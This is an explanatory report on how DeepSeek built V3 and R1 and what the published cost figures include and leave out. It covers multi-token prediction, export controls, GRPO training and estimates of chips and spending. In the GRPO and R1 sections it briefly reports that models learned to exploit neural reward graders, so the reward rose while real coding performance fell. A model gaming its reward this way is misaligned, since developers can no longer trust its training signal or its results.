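In pre-training, V3 was trained to predict the next two tokens at each position. A small one-layer module predicts the second, using the main network's internal representation and the correct first token. Its errors count towards training with a weight of 0.3 for most of the run and 0.1 towards the end. DeepSeek's engineers thought this would provide more training signal from each passage, and might help the network form internal representations useful for predicting later tokens.

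They tested it on models of 16 billion and 229 billion parameters, training each with and without the extra module and removing the module before the tests. These are the results for the larger model:

| Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.5 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 72.3 | 74.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.5 | 66.6 |

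The gain on HumanEval amounts to only about 15 more correct answers, because the test has 164 problems. The other changes are small, and one is a loss. The smaller model improved on nearly every test, including MMLU, which makes it more likely that the method helps a little in general. DeepSeek did not estimate how much extra training would have produced the same improvement, so the effect on V3's cost is unknown.

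After training, the module can also predict the second token ahead while the main network produces the first, and the main network checks that prediction in its next pass. Zhao and colleagues report that 80% to 90% of these predictions are right and that V3 generates text 1.8 times as fast as a result. The checking adds some work, so a busy server handles slightly less text in total, but each user gets an answer sooner.

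### Old ideas and new ones

The mixture of experts predates DeepSeek, and Raschka notes that the shared expert goes back to a 2022 paper on a system called DeepSpeedMoE. Zhao and colleagues credit the idea of predicting several tokens to earlier work by Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta. DualPipe built on existing schedules for running a network split into stages, and at least one of those schedules already fed in batches from both ends.

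The 8-bit training was new in a narrower sense. Nvidia's software had supported it for some time, and Patel and colleagues wrote that the leading American laboratories were already using it. Zhao and colleagues claim only that V3 was the first open-source large model to use it. DeepSeek's contribution was to make it work in a very large mixture-of-experts model and publish the method.

DeepSeek introduced MLA, the balancing biases, and the use of many small experts where others used a few large ones, all before V3. MLA and the small experts were already in V2, which DeepSeek released seven months earlier. The Decoder reported at the time that V2 had cost 42.5% less to train than DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model and could generate text up to 5.76 times as fast. V3 came out of a year of steady work, and the $5.576 million excludes the cost of that work.

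Patel and colleagues predicted in January 2025 that Western laboratories would copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately. They were partly right. Most large open-weight models now use a mixture of experts, although some versions differ from DeepSeek's. Llama 4 Maverick uses two large experts per token, while V3 uses nine small ones. The French company Mistral copied V3 most closely. Its Large 3 model adopted V3's architecture with somewhat larger experts, according to Raschka in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*. He also describes Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as a DeepSeek-like model with a trillion parameters.

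MLA has spread less evenly. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists the designs of 138 models, nearly all with open weights. By December 2026, 36 of them used MLA or a close variant, and 30 of those came from developers other than DeepSeek. Those 30 include recent models from Moonshot, Zhipu, Tencent and Baidu in China, Mistral's Large 4 and the Russian GigaChat 4. But 96 models use GQA or something similar, among them Llama 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron series and Amazon's Ergo. Most of the big American developers have therefore kept the older method in their open models, though what they use in their closed ones is not public.

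### Did the chip restrictions force the innovation?

Many commentators explained V3 as a product of scarcity. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, put the case most strongly. He argued that DeepSeek's design decisions "only make sense if you are constrained to the H800" (quoted in Willison, 2025). With H100s, he thought, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and made far fewer optimisations for slow links. He pointed in particular to the 20 processing units, which he thought DeepSeek could spare because each chip had more computing power than its links could keep supplied (reproduced in Thoresson, 2025, *DeepSeek FAQ*).

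Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek explain that they designed V3 around the H800's slower NVLink, which carries 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 on the H100. They avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits each multiplication between several chips, because it needs fast links within the machine.

Patel and colleagues, by contrast, see V3 as part of a regular pattern in which developers reach a given level of ability with less and less computing. They also stress that DeepSeek was not especially short of hardware. The H800 computes as fast as the H100, and High-Flyer had its stock of A100s.

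The techniques mostly support Patel and colleagues. MLA saves memory, but the export rules did not reduce the H800's memory, nor did they slow its 8-bit arithmetic. Multi-token prediction came from researchers at Meta, who had plenty of H100s. The mixture of experts creates heavy traffic between chips, which a developer worried only about slow links would want to avoid.

Even the communication work is useful on chips other than the H800, so Thompson's claim that the design makes sense only on an H800 is too strong. Epoch AI estimates that the worst bottleneck is the network between machines, which the export rules had not slowed. Meta trained Llama 3 on H100s with network links of the same speed. NVLink is about four times as fast as the network on DeepSeek's machines. On an H100 machine with the same network cards, it would be nine times as fast, which makes it even more worthwhile to send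 one copy over the network and pass it on over NVLink. Nvidia's engineers used DeepSeek's communication library when they ran V3's design on H100s, and Mistral chose the architecture although it could buy unrestricted chips.

The chip shortage might still have motivated DeepSeek. A company that can't buy more chips has a strong reason to spend months on code that saves a fraction of its computing time, while Meta, with 16,000 H100s for one run, could train a simpler dense model. But the same export rules applied to every Chinese developer, and they did not all respond this way. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, which came out three months before V3, was dense and used GQA. DeepSeek also had staff able to do this work and an owner willing to pay for it without expecting products soon.

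The restrictions had a clearer effect on the size of the run. Zhao and colleagues write that V3's network could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited them to just over 2,000. Thompson was probably right on this point. With eight times as many chips, DeepSeek would have had good reason to train a larger model or use more text, which would have raised the cost.

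## How R1 was made from V3 and why that step was cheap

DeepSeek built R1 from the version of V3 that had finished pre-training but had not yet been fine-tuned into an assistant. DeepSeek reports that the extra training took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the GPU-hours used to train V3.

DeepSeek's first paper on R1, in January 2025, described the method but gave no cost. In September, *Nature* published a revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025). Its supplementary material lists the chip time and most of the training settings. A longer edition of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes this material.

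### Learning from groups of answers

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer. In mathematics, a program can compare the model's final result with the known one. For programming problems, it can run the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek turned these scores into training with group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a method its researchers had introduced in earlier work. It has four steps:

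1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question. It picks each token partly at random, so the answers differ.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, *r*, for a correct result and for the required layout.
3. The software compares each reward with the rest of the group and calculates the answer's "advantage", *A*.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one become less likely.

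The advantage of answer *i* is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 have the correct layout. Every answer gets the same layout points, so these cancel out when the software subtracts the mean. That leaves a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

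| Right answers in the group | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 of 16 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 of 16 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 of 16 | no signal | no signal |

Rare successes and rare failures therefore have a strong effect on the model. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, even if the working took several wrong turns before it reached the right result. To keep the updates from going too far, the software caps the effect of any large change in an answer's probability and applies a small penalty when the model drifts from a recent copy of itself.

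GRPO is cheaper than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method most developers used before it. PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the final reward from a half-finished answer. This takes a lot of memory and computing, and the prediction is especially hard for a reasoning model, which may later reverse what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. When DeepSeek compared the two methods on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting but nearly caught up once the engineers tuned it. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it costs less and needs less tuning.

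The last row of the table shows why the method needs a strong model to start from. V3's base model got 15.6% of the problems right on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. If it had the same chance on every training question, 93% of its groups would contain at least one right answer. A model with a 1% chance would produce one in only 15% of its groups, and it would learn nothing from the computing used on the other 85%. Epoch AI made the same point in January 2025, and considered most of the difficulty in making R1 to be getting a good, cheap and fast base model.

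### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first applied GRPO to V3's base model without showing it any worked examples, and called the result R1-Zero. The prompt told the model only to reason first and then answer. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers in all. Over 10,400 steps, that came to about 5.3 million answers.

The training questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, and all had answers that a program could check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct. It also did not use a neural network to grade the reasoning, because it had found that models learn to exploit such graders in long training runs.

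Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the model's most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem raised accuracy to 86.7%. The finished V3 assistant scored 39.2% on the same contest, so ordinary fine-tuning could have produced some of the rise from 15.6%, but most of it came from reinforcement learning.

R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek says the model developed this behaviour by itself, since nobody had shown it how to reason. There are two reasons to be careful with that claim. V3's pre-training text included a lot of mathematics and code and, as DeepSeek acknowledges, many examples of worked reasoning. Also, the use of "wait" rose most sharply after step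 8,000, close to when the engineers doubled the maximum answer length, a change they credit with a jump in both accuracy and the length of answers.

R1-Zero was a poor product because it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at writing and general questions. It scored 46.6 on IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows formatting instructions, while the V3 assistant scored 86.1.

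### From R1-Zero to R1

To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3's base model and used R1-Zero as a source of examples. There were four stages:

1. **First fine-tuning.** R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, V3 rewrote more to match, and people checked the results. The base model then learned from these examples.
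2. **Reinforcement learning on reasoning.** DeepSeek used GRPO again with similar settings. It added a reward for the share of words in the right language, which made the working easier to read but slightly lowered performance.
3. **Second fine-tuning.** The model from the second stage wrote answers to a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, many of them from V3's own fine-tuning data. It then trained V3's base model afresh on all 800,000.
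4. **Final reinforcement learning.** This stage lasted 1,700 steps. In the last 400, DeepSeek added general requests, which separate neural networks scored for helpfulness and safety.

The next table shows how the scores changed. In AlpacaEval 2.0, another language model judges answers to general requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
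| After the first fine-tuning | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After the second fine-tuning | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

R1 was barely better at AIME than R1-Zero, which had needed no human examples. The later stages mostly made the model readable and useful, and they were small. The 800,000 examples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, 0.03% of V3's pre-training text, though the model was trained on them two or three times.

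DeepSeek kept the helpfulness training to 400 steps because longer runs taught the model to exploit the network that scored its answers, not because the company lacked chips. In those runs, the model's reward kept rising while its results in programming contests fell.

### The $294,000 figure

Section B.4.4 of the supplementary material gives the chip time, again priced at an assumed $2 an hour:

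| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1 on 512 H800 GPUs, a quarter as many as it had used for V3. R1-Zero took about 198 hours and R1 about 80. These figures leave out earlier trials on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model.

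R1 was built from V3, so its full cost includes V3's. R1-Zero and R1 together added about 5% to V3's cost, bringing the total to $5.87 million.

Some news coverage blurred this distinction. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* said below its headline that DeepSeek had made the model for $300,000, although the article explained that this was on top of about $6 million for V3. *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters report published by CTV News, quoted the figure alongside a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman was referring to the expensive stage that the $294,000 excludes. The report also gave R1's training time as 80 hours, omitting the 198 hours for R1-Zero.

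In January 2025, outsiders had expected this step to cost more. Epoch AI estimated about $1 million. Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek had deliberately left out the figure because it "would show that they have more GPUs than their narrative suggests". They thought generating training data, in particular, must have taken a lot of computing.

The disclosed numbers don't support Patel and colleagues. A run on 512 chips would not have revealed a hidden stockpile, and creating the data took only 5,000 GPU-hours. The supplement confirmed for the first time that DeepSeek owned A100s, but High-Flyer's purchase of 10,000 of them was already well known. A company that wanted to hide its chips could publish a false figure, so the disclosed numbers still need independent verification.

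### Rerunning Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI based its $1 million on this formula for the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero:

FLOP = number of answers × tokens per answer × 37 billion parameters × 8

The estimate uses 8 FLOP per parameter for each token instead of the usual 6 because V3's attention roughly doubles the arithmetic needed to generate a token in answers of this length.

The January paper did not give the batch size, so Epoch AI took it from DeepSeek's earlier work and called it the biggest uncertainty in the estimate. The table below compares Epoch AI's assumptions with the settings DeepSeek later disclosed. DeepSeek's text doesn't give an average answer length for the whole run, so both columns use Epoch AI's assumption of 4,000 tokens.

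| | Epoch AI's assumptions | Disclosed settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Total answers | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Training compute | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| GPU-hours | about 500,000 | 101,000 |
| Utilisation | 23% | about 1% |

R1-Zero needed about a hundredth of the arithmetic and a fifth of the chip time that Epoch AI had assumed, so each chip must have averaged about 17 trillion FLOP per second, compared with 340 trillion in V3's pre-training. R1-Zero's average was roughly 1% of the figure Epoch AI used for a chip's top speed. Epoch AI had assumed the same utilisation as in pre-training and had dismissed even 5% as unrealistically low. It overestimated both the arithmetic and the chips' speed, and these errors partly cancelled out, so its dollar estimate for R1-Zero was only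 about five times too high.

The 1% figure is rough because R1-Zero's answers grew longer over the run and the formula leaves out some passes through the network. With an average of 10,000 tokens per answer and 12 FLOP instead of 8, utilisation would still be only about 4%.

Such a low rate makes sense given how the training worked. In each round, the model wrote 8,192 answers, which the software then used for 16 training steps. The run had 650 rounds, averaging about 18 minutes each. DeepSeek served R1 to customers at 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an answer at the original limit of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, while an average one of 4,000 takes 80 seconds, so the chips would have spent much of each round waiting for a few very long answers. Even at the start of a round, each chip had only 16 answers to work on, and the software also had to move models in and out of memory between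 writing, scoring and training.

The calculation gives no sign that DeepSeek understated its hours. The arithmetic would have taken only about 1,200 GPU-hours at full speed, and DeepSeek reported more than 80 times as many. Outsiders can't verify the number of steps or answers. But Nvidia reported a similar amount of chip time for its reasoning model, Llama-Nemotron Ultra, whose test results were comparable to R1's. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, the Nvidia model's reinforcement learning took 140,000 H100-hours, less than 1% of the pre-training compute of the Meta model it started from. Nvidia had a head start because it first fine-tuned the model on answers written by R1.

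### The crossover argument

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, offered an explanation for R1's low cost about a week after its release. He had reasons to play down what DeepSeek had done, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he wrote the essay to defend export controls on chips. But his argument can be tested, and a figure DeepSeek later published fits it well.

Amodei observes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that models improve steadily as developers multiply their training budgets. In his illustration, a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Until 2024, developers had mostly scaled up pre-training, where the next tenfold increase was already very expensive. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was a new kind of training, and every company was still spending little on it. Raising that spending from $0.1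 million to $1 million was enough for "huge gains".

Any company with a strong pre-trained model could therefore make a good reasoning model for little extra money. Amodei thought that producing R1 from V3 was "probably very cheap" and that V3 was the real innovation. He called this moment a "crossover point" and expected it to pass quickly, because companies were already trying to raise their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. Fewer companies would then be able to keep up.

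Patel and colleagues explained DeepSeek's fast catch-up with o1 in much the same way, and they expected the gap to widen as spending grew. This fits poorly with their suspicion that R1's training had used a revealing number of chips.

The $294,000 falls within Amodei's range of $0.1 million to $1 million. This step seems to have been cheap for the leading labs too. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large improvement over GPT-4o to a new training method rather than much more training compute.

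### What the leading labs spent afterwards

Amodei's prediction about spending came true within months. OpenAI used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, which came four months earlier. Epoch AI took this to mean compute for reasoning. It calculated that at this pace, reasoning training would use as much compute as the largest training runs in perhaps a year, and would then have to grow more slowly.

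In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* still described labs' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pre-training. A month later, Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported that xAI had used ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3. xAI ran this training on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, and its scale matched that of pre-training, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *xAI Launches Grok 4 to Enhance Reasoning and Multimodal Understanding*.

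Epoch AI estimates that all of Grok 4's training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, or about $2 an hour, the same rate DeepSeek assumed. If half of that went on reinforcement learning, which is a guess based on xAI's description, xAI spent about $245 million on it, more than 800 times what DeepSeek spent to turn V3 into R1. Even a tenth would be $49 million.

OpenAI relied on the same kind of training for longer. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base model, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. By January 2026, Anthropic was discussing spending more than $1 billion a year on reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks and simulated workplaces in which models practise, according to *The Economics of Reinforcement Learning* (Cuofano, 2026). That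 planned spending is more than 3,000 times R1's figure and doesn't include the chips.

Higher spending doesn't necessarily buy a lasting lead. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses OpenAI's published results to compare two ways of improving a model, giving it more reinforcement learning and letting it reason at greater length for each answer. He finds that the cost of reinforcement learning rises very quickly. Matching the gain from 100 times as much reasoning typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He argues that developers could afford such increases only because they started from a very low base, and that further ones will soon be impractical. Like Amodei, he thinks the cheap gains were temporary. But if Ord is right, the leaders will also get less and less for their money, which would make it easier for others to stay close.

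The part of Amodei's argument about who could keep up has held up less clearly. *Composer 2.5* describes a model that Cursor, a coding-tool company, built in 2026. Like Nvidia, Cursor started from a published model, in this case the open weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. A company without a strong base model could therefore still compete, but the extra training was no longer a small addition. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that writes about AI tools, cites an outside estimate that Cursor's own post-training made up about 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5. The equivalent share for R1 was about 5%. In May 2026 Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing and a cluster equivalent to a million H100s.

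## What the figure leaves out

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* itself states that the $5.576 million excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, engineers train two versions of a model that differ in one feature to measure how much that feature contributes. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of preparing the training text and training the other models that V3 learned from. For the chips, it includes only an assumed rent for the hours of the training run.

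Some critics have said the figure leaves out costs that it actually includes. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst who gave written testimony to the US House science committee, correctly pointed out that the figure omits the hundreds of experiments that came before the final run. He also said that it omits post-training, but DeepSeek's table includes 5,000 GPU-hours for it.

### Experiments and failed runs

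DeepSeek described some of its experiments in enough detail for outsiders to estimate their cost. The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3's pre-training, also applies to the test models. The table's estimates for the 8-bit tests depend on the assumption that those models used as many parameters per token as the other test models of their size.

| What DeepSeek tested | Runs | Parameters used per token | Tokens per run | Total FLOP |
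|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing biases, small model | 2 | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0.4 × 10²³ |
| Balancing biases, large model | 2 | 20.9 billion | 578 billion | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| Predicting two tokens, small model | 2 | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0.4 × 10²³ |
| Predicting two tokens, large model | 2 | 20.9 billion | 540 billion | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| 8-bit arithmetic, small model | 2 | 2.4 billion | 1.33 trillion | 0.4 × 10²³ |
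| 8-bit arithmetic, large model | 2 | 20.9 billion | 900 billion | 2.3 × 10²³ |
| Larger scaling blocks (training broke down) | 1 | 2.4 billion | 300 billion | 0.04 × 10²³ |
| Total | 13 | | | 6.3 × 10²³ |

These 13 runs needed about 19% as much arithmetic as V3's pre-training. If the chips worked as fast as they did for V3, the runs took roughly 510,000 GPU-hours and cost about $1 million at $2 an hour. The true cost may be lower if DeepSeek reused one baseline model for several comparisons, or higher because half of the 8-bit tests used slower 16-bit arithmetic.

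A million dollars is roughly the minimum the experiments could have cost, because 12 of the 13 runs tested features that DeepSeek kept, and researchers usually try many ideas that they later drop. Patel and colleagues wrote that multi-head latent attention alone took a team several months and a lot of GPU time. Amodei said that DeepSeek and its American rivals also use their spare chips to train larger models, some of which need more than one attempt. DeepSeek reported that V3's final run needed no restarts from an earlier point, but has not said how many previous attempts it abandoned.

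### Earlier models and an internal teacher

DeepSeek took V3's attention method and its many small experts from V2, which it relied on as proof that both worked. With another earlier model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, it had found that a model can learn to fill a gap in the middle of a document without getting worse at ordinary prediction. DeepSeek used this gap-filling exercise on a tenth of V3's training text.

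V2 used 21 billion parameters per token, 57% as many as V3. Even if DeepSeek had trained V2 on as much text as V3, pre-training would have cost only about $3.0 million at V3's training speed and GPU price. It isn't obvious how much of this to count toward V3, because DeepSeek also sold V2 as a product. But the final training runs of earlier models probably add millions of dollars to V3's cost, not hundreds of millions.

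A less familiar omission is the model DeepSeek used to train V3 to reason. According to the technical report, DeepSeek already had an internal version of R1 when it turned V3 into an assistant. R1's answers to problems in mathematics, code and logic were accurate but too long and badly formatted. DeepSeek therefore trained a separate "expert model" for each field on a mixture of ordinary answers and R1's answers, with instructions to reflect and check. After hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning, the expert models combined R1's accuracy with a more concise style. DeepSeek then used them to generate reasoning examples and kept the best ones for fine-tuning V3.

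DeepSeek tested this method on V2.5, the model before V3. The extra examples raised its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, from 74.6 to 83.2. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 31.1 to 37.4. The average answer on MATH-500 also doubled in length.

The post-training entry in V3's cost table is only $10,000, partly because the expensive training had already been done on these other models. DeepSeek hasn't published what they cost. The released versions of R1-Zero and R1 took $294,000 of chip time, so if the internal model cost about the same, it would add 5% to V3's cost. R1 also used some of V3's fine-tuning data, so the two models' costs can't be fully separated. Leaving out these other models matters more for explaining V3's ability than for estimating its cost.

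### Data and staff

DeepSeek gives no cost for its training text. It reports that the text contains more mathematics, code and languages than V2's did, and that it improved the software that removes duplicates. The fine-tuning set contained 1.5 million examples. For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, V2.5 wrote the answers and human annotators checked them.

The technical report credits about 150 people with research and engineering, about 30 with data annotation and 18 with business and compliance. Ten of the researchers and engineers had left by the time it came out. The total, nearly 200, is higher than the 150 employees Patel and colleagues counted, though some of these people may have worked for the hedge fund High-Flyer, which shares staff with DeepSeek. Some of the expertise also came from High-Flyer. Liang told Yu in 2023 that many of its original team had worked on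 AI.

Pay is harder to estimate. Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek "allegedly" offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. If all 150 researchers and engineers earned that much, they would cost $195 million a year, but offers to a few sought-after people are a poor guide to average pay. Even at an average cost of $50,000 each, 200 people would cost $10 million a year, nearly twice the price of the final run. DeepSeek therefore very likely spent more on the people who developed V3 than on the final run.

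### How DeepSeek got its chips

High-Flyer's purchase of 10,000 A100s in 2021 gave DeepSeek scarce hardware and helped it hire. According to a Reuters report on R1's cost, published by CTV News, DeepSeek attracted some of China's best researchers partly because few other Chinese companies had an A100 cluster.

In October 2022 the United States banned exports of the A100 and the newer H100 to China. The rules applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and link speed, as Allen explains. The H800 was legal because its slower links kept it under one of those limits. The US government banned the H800 as well in October 2023, so DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about a year to buy it legally. Patel and colleagues consider this delay the main reason DeepSeek could build such a large cluster.

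Nvidia then made the H20, which has much less processing power but full-speed links and more memory. It is much less useful for training, but it suits a company that has to serve many customers, because generating text depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory.

SemiAnalysis, the firm that Patel and colleagues work for, estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20. The German technology site heise online added the older A100s and gave this breakdown of the firm's estimate:

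| Chip | Estimated number | Legal to export to China | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | until October 2022 | older generation |
| H800 | 10,000 | until October 2023 | slower links |
| H20 | 30,000 | yes, as of January 2025 | much less processing power |
| H100 | 10,000 | never | none |

The H100s are the disputed part. Amodei said that any H100s DeepSeek owned must have been smuggled, since the export rules had covered the chip from its release. He also noted that Nvidia had said DeepSeek's work complied fully with export controls. In June 2025 US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained "large volumes" of H100s after the controls took effect. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. The Reuters report published by CTV News doesn't include a number for the alleged H100s, so it isn't evidence for the estimate of 10,000.

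A much lower figure for the whole fleet appeared in July 2026, when a transcript of Liang's May meeting with investors spread online in China. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), a version of the transcript with a summary, puts DeepSeek's fleet at the equivalent of about 20,000 Hopper chips, roughly a tenth of what the American leaders have. Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, warned that speech-recognition software had produced the text, an AI had edited it, and its numbers might be wrong. Li and Wen (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*, report that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed the contents to National Business Daily. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) was more cautious, describing the viral comments on US-Chinese competition only as "widely attributed" to Liang.

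The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the SemiAnalysis estimate. The 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s would make up nearly all of the 20,000, leaving almost nothing for the H20s, the A100s and anything bought in the following 16 months. Either SemiAnalysis counted too many chips or the figure in the transcript covers only part of the fleet.

Both numbers fit Liang's July 2024 remark, quoted by Sanderson and colleagues, that the constraint was chips, not money. The transcript also attributes the gap in talent between China and the United States largely to computing power, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. For a company short of chips, a price of $2 an hour understates what it gives up to train a model, because 2,048 chips can't be used for research during the two months of training, and the company can't easily buy more.

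### The $1.6 billion estimate

Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million. Many readers took the $1.6 billion figure as the true cost of V3, but it has several weaknesses even as an estimate of DeepSeek's hardware spending.

The article doesn't explain how the analysts counted the chips, but refers readers to the firm's accelerator model, a separate product. It is also unclear how many chips were running when DeepSeek trained V3, because the article says DeepSeek has "access to" 50,000 Hopper chips and then mentions orders for many more H20s. Patel and colleagues were "confident" only of a much lower figure, more than $500 million.

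Other people's statements add little independent support. Amodei valued the 50,000 chips at about $1 billion, but he took the chip count from published reports and wrote that he could not be sure it was right. He had said in interviews that all 50,000 were H100s, but he corrected this in his essay. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, also said on CNBC that they were all H100s, and heise online suspected he had misunderstood the estimate.

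The $944 million has no stated time period. Spread over 60,000 chips, it comes to about $15,700 each. Press puts the cost of operating a chip at $5,000 to $10,000 a year. At that rate, the $944 million would cover roughly two or three years, so it shouldn't be read as an annual budget.

DeepSeek also shares the chips with High-Flyer. Patel and colleagues say the two companies use them for trading, research, training and answering customers' requests, but give no breakdown by use. The smallest setup DeepSeek used to serve V3 to customers had 32 chips to read prompts and 320 to write answers, and a popular service needs many such setups.

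Even an exact figure for the hardware's purchase price would overstate V3's hardware cost, because the servers were still usable after V3 was finished. DeepSeek could use them for R1, for its customers and for its next models, and High-Flyer could use them for trading.

The $5.576 million already includes a share of the hardware cost, because it is based on a rental price that has to cover the chips. The SemiAnalysis estimate implies an average of about $27,000 per chip, which would put the 2,048 chips that trained V3 at about $55 million. The final run used them for 57 days, or 3.9% of a four-year working life, and that share of their cost is $2.1 million. The other $3.5 million of the assumed rent covers electricity, buildings, maintenance and profit. Adding the price of the chips to the $5.576 million therefore counts part of the hardware twice.

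Dividing V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours by the hours that a fleet can supply in a year shows how little the final run reveals about DeepSeek's total computing:

| Number of chips | GPU-hours in a year | Share used by V3's final run |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 (the cluster that trained V3) | 17.9 million | 15.5% |
| 10,000 (estimated H800s) | 87.6 million | 3.2% |
| 20,000 (figure in the 2026 transcript) | 175.2 million | 1.6% |
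| 50,000 (estimated Hopper chips) | 438 million | 0.6% |

If DeepSeek had 10,000 H800s, about 97% of the chips' time that year was available for other uses. Some of that time went to V3's experiments, some went to other models and serving customers, and some was probably idle. The table counts an hour on an H20 as equal to an hour on an H800, which overstates how much training the larger fleets could do.

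The same arithmetic gives a rough upper limit for the computing behind V3. If DeepSeek had used all 10,000 H800s only for V3 during the seven months after V2's release, they would have supplied 51 million GPU-hours, worth about $100 million at DeepSeek's assumed price. The limit would be higher if DeepSeek also used many H100s. The published experiments and the final run together come to less than $7 million, so the range of possible totals is wide.

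### What other laboratories' accounts suggest

Other companies' accounts help to narrow this range. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on all R&D computing with the cost of the final runs for their released models. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's training compute. The last row of the table applies each company's ratio to V3.

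| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D computing in about a year | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| R&D computing for V3 at the same ratio | $58 million | $25 million | $45 million |

Staff costs come on top of this. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending lists $48 million for staff at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, about a third of what it spent on R&D computing. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff in the first half of the year, or 39% of its R&D computing spending. Adding staff costs in these proportions puts V3's development cost at about $33 million to $81 million.

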